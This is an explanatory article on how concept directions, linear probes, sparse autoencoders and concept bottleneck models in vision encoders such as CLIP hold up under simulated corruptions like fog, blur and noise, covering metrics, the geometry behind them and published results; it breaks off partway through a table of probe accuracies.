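# Stability of interpretable features in vision models under natural image corruptions

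## What are interpretable features, and what do corruptions do to an image?

An interpretable feature of a vision model is a quantity, computed from the model's internal values, that should represent something a person can name, such as stripes, a hooked beak or blue feathers. Researchers use these features to find out what a model has detected in an image and why it gave its answer. An image corruption is a change to the image, such as fog, blur, noise or low light, that leaves the correct answer the same. For example, the correct label for a photo of a blue jay is still "blue jay" when fog is added. It is a separate question whether the feature that represented blue feathers in the clear photo still represents them in the foggy one, and most of the direct evidence on this dates from 2025 and 2026.

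### From a photograph to a list of numbers

A colour photograph of a blue jay that is 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A vision model's encoder turns these numbers into a much shorter list, and a small final component turns that list into an answer, such as a species name.

The most common encoder in this literature is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures from the web with their captions. Its ViT-B/16 version cuts an image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch by a list of 768 numbers. Each layer updates these lists and passes information between patches, so the numbers for a patch on a bird's wing come to reflect the rest of the bird too. The encoder then outputs 512 numbers for the whole image. The list of numbers a layer produces is called an activation, and the activation at the encoder's output is called the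 embedding.

Nobody can read those 512 numbers directly. The image encoder has about 86 million parameters, which *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) points out is too many for a person to trace. Single entries in the list also tend to respond to several unrelated things, so the 300th doesn't just mean "beak". Researchers therefore treat the list as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space and look for directions in that space. They assume that things people can name correspond to directions, so that moving the point along one of them would mean bluer feathers, for example. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) sets out to examine this assumption, and everything below depends on it to some degree.

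### Concept directions and linear probes

The standard recipe for a concept direction comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Suppose the concept is "blue feathers". An analyst collects photographs that show blue feathers and a second pile of random photographs, runs both piles through the frozen model, and records the activations at one layer. Then the analyst fits a linear classifier, which is a flat boundary that puts the concept's images on one side and the random ones on the other, as far as possible. The vector perpendicular to that boundary, its normal, is the concept direction $v$ (Kim and colleagues call it a concept activation vector). For the blue jay with activation $a$, the feature's value is

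$$v \cdot a = \sum_i v_i a_i,$$

which grows as the photograph lies further towards the concept side. Thirty pictures from a search engine were enough in some of their experiments. They also used the direction to ask whether a concept matters to a class. If $h_k(a)$ is the model's score for class $k$, then $\nabla h_k(a) \cdot v$ gives the rate at which that score changes when the activation moves a little way along $v$, so one can measure how much "zebra" depends on "striped".

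A concept direction gets its name only from the images the analyst chose to define it. Any two sets of images yield a direction, even two random sets, so Kim and colleagues refit each direction many times, typically 500, against fresh random images and discarded it unless the results were consistent. A direction that passes this test can still capture more than the named concept. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because so many of the example images of CEOs showed suits and ties.

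*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) states the two assumptions behind representing a concept as a vector: a flat boundary can separate the activations of different concepts, and a single vector can capture most of what a concept means. Whether either assumption holds depends on the images used to test it, which in practice are clear photographs.

A linear probe is nearly the same device, aimed at a dataset's labels. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it as a kind of thermometer: one attaches it to a layer, takes a reading, and leaves the model alone. The probe computes

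$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wa + b),$$

where $W$ holds one row of weights per class, $b$ is a vector of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. To read 200 bird species out of the 512-number embedding, $W$ needs 200 rows of 512 weights. Alain and Bengio put probes along the depth of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The probes' error fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block.

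With a yes-or-no label such as "blue feathers", the probe's weight vector is a concept direction, and the two terms mostly reflect different uses of the same vector. If a probe performs well, the information is present in a form a linear classifier can pick up, but the rest of the model may not use it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Both of those methods need somebody to think of the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and people work out afterwards what the entries stand for. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained on vision encoders, the two halves are

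$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The first half turns the activation $a$ into a long list $z$ of feature values, with ReLU setting every negative value to zero. The second half rebuilds the activation from $z$. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of $z$ gives the amount of that direction to add. Training minimises

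$$\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values in $z$, and it pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Without a penalty like this, a dictionary this large could reconstruct the activation from thousands of small contributions that no one could interpret.

A top-k SAE enforces sparsity without a penalty by keeping the $k$ largest feature values and setting the rest to zero. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms in hazard detection on construction sites, used a top-k SAE with a dictionary four times as long as the activation and $k = 32$. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists other variants, including BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a batch of images,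 and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature.

Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE on patch activations from layer 11 of CLIP ViT-B/16, with 24,576 sparse features, 32 for every number in the activation. In an image of a blue jay, they selected the patches on the wing, took the features with the highest values there, and looked up which other ImageNet patches activated those features most. For one feature, these patches repeatedly showed blue plumage, so they named it "blue feathers". To check the name, they turned that feature down, rebuilt the activation and ran the rest of the model. The predicted species changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

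That check is much more useful than the pictures alone, as another case from Stevens and colleagues shows. They had found a CLIP feature for Brazil, which responded to Rio's cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana. When they looked for its counterpart in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, they found a feature that responded to the same pictures. But the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps, so they would have misnamed the feature if they had looked only at the Brazilian pictures.

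Naming tens of thousands of features by eye is impractical, so Chiaburu and colleagues automate it. One language model writes captions for the patches, and a second reads the captions of strongly activating images and proposes what the feature responds to. To score the proposal, a language model predicts the feature's values on other images from the explanation alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. They found that the established interpretability metrics for SAEs agreed neither with this score nor with one another. Klotz and colleagues instead match features to attributes that human annotators recorded for bird photographs. They stress that nothing in the training guarantees a match. "Striped belly", for instance, may split into one feature for the stripes and another for the belly. The name of a sparse feature is therefore often somewhat uncertain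 even on clean images, so when a name doesn't fit a corrupted image, the cause could be the original naming rather than the corruption.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has named features by design. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the classifier into two functions, $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The first, $g$, takes the image $x$ and produces one score per named concept. The second, $f$, predicts the class from those scores alone. The paper's bird model used the CUB dataset, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. In that model, $f$ was a single linear layer.

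The names here come from human annotators. Their annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow photograph got the label "black wings". The labels therefore describe the species rather than the particular picture, and a crow whose wings were lost in glare would carry the same label.

Annotating concepts by hand takes a lot of work, and newer CBMs avoid it by building on a frozen CLIP encoder. Zhang and colleagues studied three of them. Label-free CBM and Post-hoc CBM start from concept names. CLIP places phrases and images in the same space, so a phrase can supply the direction along which to score an image. DCBM cuts clean training images into segments, clusters the crops, and treats each cluster as a visual concept, which a person identifies by looking at the crops. All three models then standardise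 each concept score, subtracting its average on clean images and dividing by its standard deviation, and pass the result to a linear head. Concept $k$ contributes $W_{c,k}\,\tilde{a}_k$ to class $c$, where $\tilde{a}_k$ is the standardised score and $W_{c,k}$ is the head's weight. The explanation given to the user is a ranked list of these contributions, such as blue wing, crest and black collar for the class blue jay.

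Zhang and colleagues fitted the concept layer, the averages and spreads, and the head on clean images, then froze them all before using any corrupted images. They did this to mimic deployment, but people normally build all of these features this way. Search-engine pictures, ImageNet and CUB consist overwhelmingly of reasonably clear photographs, so a feature such as "blue feathers" is normally built without hazy pictures of blue jays.

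### What corruptions do to the picture

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard collection of image corruptions. It contains ImageNet's validation images under 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. The types fall into four families.

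| Family | Corruptions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | a lens out of focus, a textured pane, a camera moving sideways or towards the object |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | precipitation, ice on the lens, haze, strong daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | lighting conditions, local stretching, enlargement of a small image, lossy storage |

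Researchers still use this collection. Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, 2025) tested on the same 15 types and five severities. Other researchers choose corruptions to suit a particular camera. For driving, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, 2026) chose glare, fog, motion blur and a partly blocked lens, and Zhang and colleagues added sensor faults such as dead pixels and lost scan lines.

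Simulated fog works as follows. A procedure called the diamond-square algorithm first draws a random cloud map $F$. It starts from the corners of a square, sets the centre to their average plus a random offset, does the same for the midpoints of the edges, and repeats on ever smaller squares with ever smaller offsets. The result is a patchy grey cloud with values between 0 and 1, different for every image. The fog function then adds the cloud to the photograph and rescales:

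$$x' = (x + cF)\,\frac{m}{m + c},$$

where $x$ holds the pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, $m$ is the largest of them and $c$ sets the strength. In the adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code that the software library yamle carries, $c$ rises from 1.5 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5 for full-sized images. For a photograph with $m = 1$, this means that the picture's own contrast shrinks to 40% at the mildest setting and to 25% at the harshest. The cloud is the same in all three colour channels, so the jay's blue also washes out towards grey.

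The result looks convincingly like haze, but not quite like fog. *Referring Atomic Video Action Recognition* (2024), which applies the procedure to video, describes fog as a white overlay that thickens with distance, but the formula has no distance term, so a nearby bird gets as much cloud as the hills behind it.

Motion blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours along a line. Mammen and colleagues use the simplest form, a horizontal line of 15 to 34 pixels with equal weights. The yamle version tilts the line at a random angle of up to 45 degrees and gives the middle pixels more weight. At severity 5 its line is 41 pixels long, more than twice the width of a CLIP patch, so the blur smears the fine barring on the jay's wing across neighbouring patches.

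The remaining settings are mostly simple arithmetic. Gaussian noise adds a random number to every colour value, with a standard deviation that grows from 0.08 to 0.38 as severity increases. The contrast corruption pulls every pixel towards the image's average colour, leaving only 5% of the original difference at severity 5. The brightness corruption adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to each pixel's brightness. It never darkens an image, so ImageNet-C contains overexposure but no plain darkness, and represents night only indirectly, through noise and low contrast.

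Severity levels also aren't comparable across corruptions, so a result at severity 3 is hard to interpret without knowing which corruption was used. Zhang and colleagues measured the pixel difference between clean and corrupted ImageNet images as a signal-to-noise ratio, where lower means more damage. The ratio was 14.4 dB for fog at severity 1 and 24.7 dB for JPEG compression at severity 5, so the mildest fog produced roughly ten times the squared pixel error of the harshest compression.

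Simulation has a large advantage over real bad weather because it produces clean and corrupted copies of the same photograph. Any change in a feature between the two copies must come from the corruption, not from a difference in the scene.

An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation from the model, searching for a small change, often invisible to a person, that makes the model fail. Natural corruptions such as fog and motion blur are not tuned to a particular model, so corruption tests measure average performance on corrupted images, while adversarial tests estimate worst-case performance.

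Zhang and colleagues give an example of a corruption causing an error. The frozen CBM correctly identified a sulphur-crested cockatoo in a photograph. When they added salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white specks) at severity 3, the model's answer changed to American egret, another white bird, though a person still sees the cockatoo at once. A CBM still lists concepts and their contributions in such a case, but nothing in the list shows that the scores came from a damaged picture, so a user checking the explanation for mistakes would find readable reasons for the wrong answer.

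## What would it mean for a feature to keep its meaning?

Suppose a frozen model gives the feature "blue feathers" a score of 2.0 on a clear photo of a blue jay and 1.0 on the same photo with fog added. To decide whether the feature has kept its meaning, one can check whether the embedding still points the same way, whether the feature keeps its value, whether it keeps its rank among the other features, whether it still separates images with the concept from images without it, and whether editing it still has the same effect on the model's output. These five checks can give different results for the same model.

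"Stability" also has an older meaning in this literature, unrelated to image quality. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) call a sparse feature stable if a similar one is likely to reappear when they train another SAE from scratch. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) fit each concept direction 15 times and multiply its average classification score by the average cosine similarity between the fits. Both definitions concern whether a method finds the same feature when it is run again, whereas corruption studies keep the feature fixed and change the image.

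### Direction, value and order

Write $x$ for a clean photograph, $x'$ for its corrupted copy, $a$ and $a'$ for their embeddings, and $s_k(x)$ for the value of feature $k$. The cosine similarity

$$\cos(a,a') = \frac{a\cdot a'}{\|a\|\,\|a'\|}$$

is 1 if the two embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It describes the embedding as a whole and involves no particular feature.

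For a single feature, the simplest measure is the mean absolute change over $N$ images,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|s_k(x_i')-s_k(x_i)\big|,$$

which Zhang and colleagues average over corruption types and severities to get one shift score per concept. A change of 0.1 is trivial for a feature that normally varies by 1 from image to image and enormous for one that varies by 0.01. To compare features with different scales, one therefore divides by $\sigma_k$, the feature's standard deviation on clean images.

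An explanation that lists the most important concepts first depends on their order, and Zhang and colleagues measure this in three ways. They count the share of images whose top feature changes. They compare the five highest features before and after, $T$ and $T'$, by their Jaccard overlap,

$$J=\frac{|T\cap T'|}{|T\cup T'|},$$

which is 1 if all five survive, 0.25 if two do and 0.11 if one does. And they compare the whole ranking by the Spearman correlation. Without ties, it equals

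$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_k r_k^2}{K(K^2-1)},$$

where $K$ is the number of features and $r_k$ is the number of places feature $k$ has moved. An unchanged ranking gives 1, a reversed one gives −1, and an unrelated one gives about 0.

Scores can change a lot without changing order, and a small change can reverse their order, as two invented examples show. Suppose the jay's scores for blue feathers, crest and black collar are 2.0, 1.6 and 1.5, and fog halves them to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.75. The mean change is large, at 0.85, but the order is the same, so $\rho = 1$. Now suppose fog changes the scores from 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 to 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The mean change is only 0.013, but the order has reversed, and the explanation now starts with the collar.

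Order measures ignore how similar two concepts are. If "blue wings" overtakes "blue feathers" at the top of a list of several thousand concepts, a reader would hardly notice, but the top feature has changed just as much as if "lamp" had taken its place. A new order also needn't change the model's answer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, motion blur visibly reordered the concepts for a cockatoo, but the model still named the right species.

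### How a moderate shift can reorder everything

At the highest corruption severity on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.72 between clean and corrupted CLIP embeddings. They describe the embedding's direction as largely preserved, yet most of the concept order was lost. Geometry partly explains how both can happen.

Scale both embeddings to length 1. The distance between them is then

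$$\|a'-a\| = \sqrt{2-2\cos(a,a')} = \sqrt{2-1.44} \approx 0.75.$$

If a feature's score is $w\cdot a$, the corruption changes it by $w\cdot(a'-a)$. This change can be as large as 0.75 times the length of $w$, but only if the embedding moves exactly along $w$. If the embedding moves in a random direction in 512 dimensions, the typical change is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{512}\approx 22.6$, or about 0.033 times the length of $w$.

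Even a small shift in a feature's score matters if its scores normally differ by less. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and the feature's scores on clean photographs average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A random move of this size then typically shifts the score by more than 1.5 standard deviations, and a move straight along $w$ would shift it by 37 standard deviations. With thousands of features, each shifted by its own amount, little of the original ranking may survive.

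*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) found that CLIP's image embeddings form a shell centered well away from the origin. The distance from the origin to the shell's center is 0.94 times the shell's overall spread. The embeddings of any two photographs therefore share a large common component, and their cosine should average about $0.94^2/(0.94^2+1)\approx 0.47$ even if the photographs are unrelated. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports measured averages of 0.47 to 0.56 for three trained models and 0.99 for a ResNet with random weights.

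The cosine of 0.72 should therefore be compared with a baseline nearer 0.5 than 0. Two unrelated photographs with a cosine of 0.47 lie about 1.03 apart, so the corruption moved the embedding nearly three quarters as far as replacing the photo with a random one would have. The concept models that Zhang and colleagues tested also subtract each score's clean average, which removes the component that the embeddings share. If corruption doesn't change the average embedding, the remaining similarity is $(0.72-0.47)/(1-0.47)$, or about 0.47. They measured rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 for the concept scores on ImageNet.

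This estimate is rough because Levi and Gilboa measured a different version of CLIP on different photographs and found that the spread was uneven across directions. But it suggests that much of the contrast between a stable embedding and a scrambled concept layer comes from the scale used to interpret cosine similarity. According to *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026), cosine similarity also ignores how densely embeddings cluster in different regions, so it can't fully capture how images relate in meaning.

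### Separation and effect

None of these measures refers to anything in the picture. To ask whether "blue feathers" still tracks blue feathers, one needs images with labels. If $P$ is a set of $n_P$ images that show the concept and $Q$ a set of $n_Q$ images that don't,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_P\,n_Q}\sum_{x\in P}\sum_{y\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[s_k(x)>s_k(y)\big]$$

is the share of pairs in which the image with the concept scores higher, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing.

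A feature's AUROC under corruption can depend on which images are compared. Suppose a feature scores two blue birds 5 and 4 and two brown birds 2 and 1, and fog lowers every score by 3. Among the foggy photos, the AUROC is still 1. But a detector with its threshold fixed at 3 would miss both foggy blue birds, which now score 2 and 1. If a camera takes photos in both clear and foggy weather, foggy blue birds also have to be compared with clear brown ones. These have the same scores, so the AUROC for that comparison is 0.5.

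The reverse also happens. If the blue birds score 3.2 and 3.1 and the brown ones 3.0 and 2.9, lowering each blue score by 0.2 and raising each brown score by 0.2 swaps the two groups and takes the AUROC from 1 to 0.

As with linear probes, high separation doesn't show that the model uses the feature, which may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Finding out requires an edit. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of models that control robots, multiplies the value $z_k$ of one sparse feature by a factor $\alpha$ and adds only the resulting change to the activation $a$ at that layer:

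$$a_{\text{edited}} = a + (\alpha-1)\,z_k\,d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the feature's direction in the SAE's dictionary. Setting $\alpha=0$ removes the feature and leaves everything the SAE failed to capture untouched. One then compares the model's output before and after.

This formula is a problem for corrupted images because the size of the edit is proportional to $z_k$. If fog has halved the feature's value, removing the feature has about half the effect, even if the rest of the model uses the feature exactly as before. A fair comparison adds the same fixed amount of $d_k$ to both copies.

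*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses the term "feature-effect consistency" for how comparable a feature's effects are when one repeats the edit in different contexts. A clear and a foggy copy of one photo would be two such contexts. For concept directions, Mikriukov and colleagues work with Kim and colleagues' rate of change of a class score $h$ along the direction, $v_k\cdot\nabla h(a)$. They compared this rate on an image with its average over 50 slightly noisy copies, checking how often the sign agreed and how large the relative difference was. Applied to a clean and a corrupted copy, their second measure becomes

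$$\frac{\sum_k |v_k\cdot\nabla h(a')-v_k\cdot\nabla h(a)|}{\sum_k |v_k\cdot\nabla h(a)|}.$$

In their networks the rates were less stable in early layers than in late ones.

Effect and separation can fail independently. In a CBM with a linear head, each unit of a concept adds the same amount to a class score on every image, so the effect stays constant even if the concept scores no longer track the concepts in fog. In a middle layer, "blue feathers" might still separate the foggy jays perfectly, but removing the feature has no effect on the output because the model now relies on the bird's outline.

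Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property, and they carry over well to the question of whether a vision feature keeps its meaning. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises them, the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. The 2025 paper accepts versions of the first two and rejects the third as a criterion. Separation tests whether the activations carry the information, and editing tests whether the model uses it. Cosine, value and order only measure change, so they test neither.

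### When a feature ought to change

If fog completely hides a jay's wing, a drop in the "blue wing" score is correct, at least as a description of what the picture shows. Likewise, when a program adds snow to a photograph, a "snow" feature that rises from 0 to 5 is responding correctly. Every drift measure counts both changes as instability.

A concept score that doesn't change when the image does can be a failure. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of bird photographs and measured the average change in the concept scores. For a standard concept bottleneck model, hiding the part that a concept describes changed its score by 0.113, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one photo, the model kept its prediction for the tail's colour after they masked the tail. They conclude that such models infer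 the tail from the head or body.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, ran a similar test with blur, which is closer to a natural corruption. They used a concept embedding model, a CBM variant that stores a vector for each concept as well as a score. When they blurred the part that a concept refers to, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so the blur did affect the model's decision. Judged by mean absolute change, these concept scores would look robust.

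They also built a model in which each score depends on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Its scores did respond to blur, but often to blur on the wrong part of the bird. The model was trained on labels that are identical for every bird of a species, and it mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head. Fog that covered the wing but not the head would probably leave the "blue wing" score high, while fog that covered only the head would lower it even though the wing was still visible.

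| | "Blue wing" score falls | "Blue wing" score stays |
|---|---|---|
| Wing still visible | the feature has failed | the feature has held |
| Wing hidden | the change is correct | the score comes from something else |

An analyst can use a paired comparison to find a photograph's column but not its row, because the comparison covers only the two scores and the row depends on what the corrupted picture still shows. Knowing that the corruption caused the change doesn't help, since it is the cause in both rows. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they call ranking stability a proxy that doesn't directly assess whether the explanations are faithful.

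### What labels would have to record

The labels that come with the clean dataset are not enough to show whether a feature has kept its meaning. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-level labels of Koh and colleagues agree with the original annotations of individual photos on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A feature that only recognises the species would score well against the species-level labels. The original CUB annotations are better suited because they include a certainty rating from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely), but each comes from a single crowdworker who was looking at the clean photo.

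A concept label can also record either whether a bird's wing is blue or whether the blue is visible in the image, and only the second depends on the weather. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) uses the first kind of label. It defines a concept score as faithful if it matches the true label in expectation, $s(x)=\mathbb{E}[c\mid x]$, where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. Taken literally, this definition lets a model infer a hidden blue wing from a visible crest, since the crest is good evidence that the bird is a jay. Raman and colleagues would count the same inference as a failure. The inference is useful for naming the species, but it's misleading if the list of concepts is meant to tell a user what the model saw, which is what most people expect from it.

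To tell a correct change from a failure, people therefore need to look at the corrupted copy, preferably without having seen the clean one, and record whether the attribute is visible and how sure they are. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) describes CUB-S, a set of graded labels of this kind for bird photographs. For a sparse feature, people could look at the corrupted images that activate it most and judge whether its name still fits. They would presumably accept "snow" for simulated snowflakes and reject it for the white specks of sensor noise, even if the feature's value rose by the same amount in both.

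The accuracy of the final prediction cannot replace these judgements. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a classifier can reach competitive accuracy using meaningless concept scores from random projections.

Some cases need less work. If the corruption is a black patch, an analyst can check whether it covers the wing, because CUB records the position of 15 body parts. If the corruption is so mild that people can still see every attribute, the bottom row of the table is empty, and any substantial fall in a correct score is a failure. Drift is therefore easiest to interpret at low severity. It is hardest to tell how much of the drift is a failure at severity 5, where the measured drift is largest.

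## Do concept directions and linear probes still read correctly on corrupted images?

A direction for "blue feathers" fitted on clear photographs can fail on foggy ones for two reasons. The encoder may have lost the information about the feathers, so it can't be recovered along any direction. Or the information may still be there, but along a different direction or shifted across the old threshold, in which case refitting on foggy photographs would recover it. Few researchers have tested concept directions on corrupted images directly. Most of the evidence comes from studies of whether concept directions carry over from one dataset to another and whether linear probes can still read an image's class after corruption.

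### A bound on the error

Schmalwasser and colleagues treat a change of dataset as a covariate shift, in which the images look different but the concepts keep the same meaning. They ask whether the concept projection, the set of directions that turns an activation into concept scores, stays faithful on the images people will use it on.

Those images often have no concept labels, so people fit the projection on a different, labelled dataset. Let $J_{\text{aux}}$ be the average absolute difference between scores and true labels on the labelled dataset, and $J_{\text{task}}$ the same error on the images of interest. For fog, these would be the clear and the foggy photographs. A result from domain adaptation, the theory of training a model on one kind of data and using it on another, relates the two errors:

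$$J_{\text{task}} \;\le\; J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \Omega + \lambda .$$

The divergence $d$ measures how far apart the two sets of images are for the type of classifier in use. Any two such classifiers disagree at some rate on each set, and $d$ is twice the largest gap between the two rates across all pairs of classifiers. The term $\Omega$ accounts for the finite number of images and grows with the flexibility of the classifier. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that a single projection could reach on both sets.

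Nobody can search through every pair of classifiers, so Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate $d$ with a discriminator, a linear classifier that they train to tell the two sets apart from their activations. If it gets a fraction $\epsilon$ of the images wrong, then

$$d \approx 2(1-2\epsilon).$$

A discriminator that performs at chance has $\epsilon = 0.5$ and gives a divergence of 0, while a perfect one gives 2. The estimate is useful in practice because it needs no concept labels for the new images.

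Suppose the average error on clear photographs is 0.05. If the discriminator gets 40% of the images wrong, the divergence term adds 0.2, so the bound is 0.25 before the last two terms. If it gets only 5% wrong, the divergence term adds 0.9. With a perfect discriminator the bound exceeds 1, which makes it useless if scores and labels both lie between 0 and 1, since the error then can't exceed 1.

### What happened when the dataset changed

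Schmalwasser and colleagues first tested this on Elements, a synthetic dataset of geometric objects that differ in shape, colour and texture. They froze a small network trained on images of several objects and ran it on images of a single object. They fitted the concept directions on four kinds of image and compared each direction with the one they got from the single-object images and their true labels.

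| Images used for fitting | Cosine with the reference direction | Concept accuracy on the fitting images | Concept accuracy on single objects | Class accuracy with a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 100% | 70% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.57 | 82% | 89% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 0.47 | 98% | 77% | 21% |

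The last column comes from a classifier that applies the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes and can't adapt to faulty scores. With directions fitted on abstract patterns, it got only 21% of the classes right, compared with about 3% for guessing. A classifier trained on the same scores got 100% because it could learn to use them regardless of what they measured, as it can with random projections.

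The second row shows a milder failure. The direction was almost exactly right, but 30% of the yes-or-no concept labels it produced were wrong. The threshold was probably misplaced, because the fixed rule still found the right class 99% of the time, so the relative sizes of the scores must have been mostly intact. Fog that lowered every score equally, as in the earlier example of the blue and brown birds, would have the same effect. An analyst could correct this error without learning a new direction.

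Schmalwasser and colleagues then paired the four kinds of image in every combination and compared the estimated divergence between the two sets with the generalization error, which is the difference between a concept classifier's error on one set and on the other. The correlation between divergence and generalization error was above 0.9.

They repeated the comparison with photographs, using CUB and Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts. They matched concepts by hand, such as "bill" in CUB with "beak" in Broden, and found a correlation above 0.85. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because two datasets allow only four combinations, two of which pair a dataset with itself. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect the difference between matched and unmatched data.

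The training sets for the photographs also combined positive examples from one dataset with negative examples from the other, to imitate an analyst who has no labelled examples of the concept in the new data. A classifier for "beak" could therefore do well in training by learning to tell Broden from CUB. Similarly, a direction for "blue feathers" fitted on clear photographs of blue birds and foggy photographs of brown ones would partly represent clear weather. Some of the measured error may come from mixing the datasets this way. The usual method of fitting only on clear photographs avoids this mixing.

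### How far fog resembles a change of dataset

Fog changes how a scene looks without changing what is in it, whereas a change of dataset replaces the objects, backgrounds and compositions. Fog is the simpler case in that respect, but the bound fits it less well.

The divergence counts every difference between the two sets, including differences that don't affect the concept. Suppose fog adds the same vector $u$ to every activation. A concept score $v\cdot a$ then changes by $v\cdot u$, which is zero if $u$ is perpendicular to the concept direction $v$. Even then, a discriminator can separate clear from foggy images perfectly if $u$ is long enough. Clean and corrupted images are often easy to tell apart, even in a network's early layers, so the bound will often be too loose to use. A large divergence therefore doesn't establish that the concept has failed, though a small one would be reassuring.

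The other difficulty is that $\lambda$ may be large on corrupted images. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat it as negligible, because if a concept means the same in both datasets, one rule should work for both. This also requires that the projection can express the rule. If heavy fog removes most of the colour from the activation, there may be no linear projection that reads "blue feathers" well in both clear and foggy photographs, even though the meaning hasn't changed. In that case $\lambda$ is large, and the discriminator can't measure it. Their experiments covered shifts between datasets, so it's unknown whether the divergence would also rank fog, blur and noise by how much they impair the reading of concepts.

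### Probes at every layer

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, tested linear probes on corrupted images, but the probes predicted classes such as "bird" or "truck" instead of concepts. They froze networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and trained a linear probe on each layer. They then tested the probes on corrupted copies of photographs from those collections, taken from CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, using only the highest corruption severity.

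They trained the probes in two ways, each testing a different way a direction can fail. In the "few-shot" version, they fitted the probe on labelled images with the same corruption as the test images, which measures whether any linear probe can still read the class. In the main comparison, "few" meant half the corrupted images, or about 5,000. In the "zero-shot" version, they fitted the probe only on clean images, as people normally do with concept directions, and this measures whether those weights still work on corrupted images.

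These are the few-shot accuracies, averaged over corruptions, for a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT), the type of network CLIP ViT-B/16 also uses. "Last" means the last activation before the network's own classifier.

| Layer probed | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100-C | ViT, CIFAR-10-C | ViT, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth from last | 74.6% | 30.4% | 73.5% | 42.0% |
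| Third from last | 75.7% | 42.7% | 75.2% | 41.8% |
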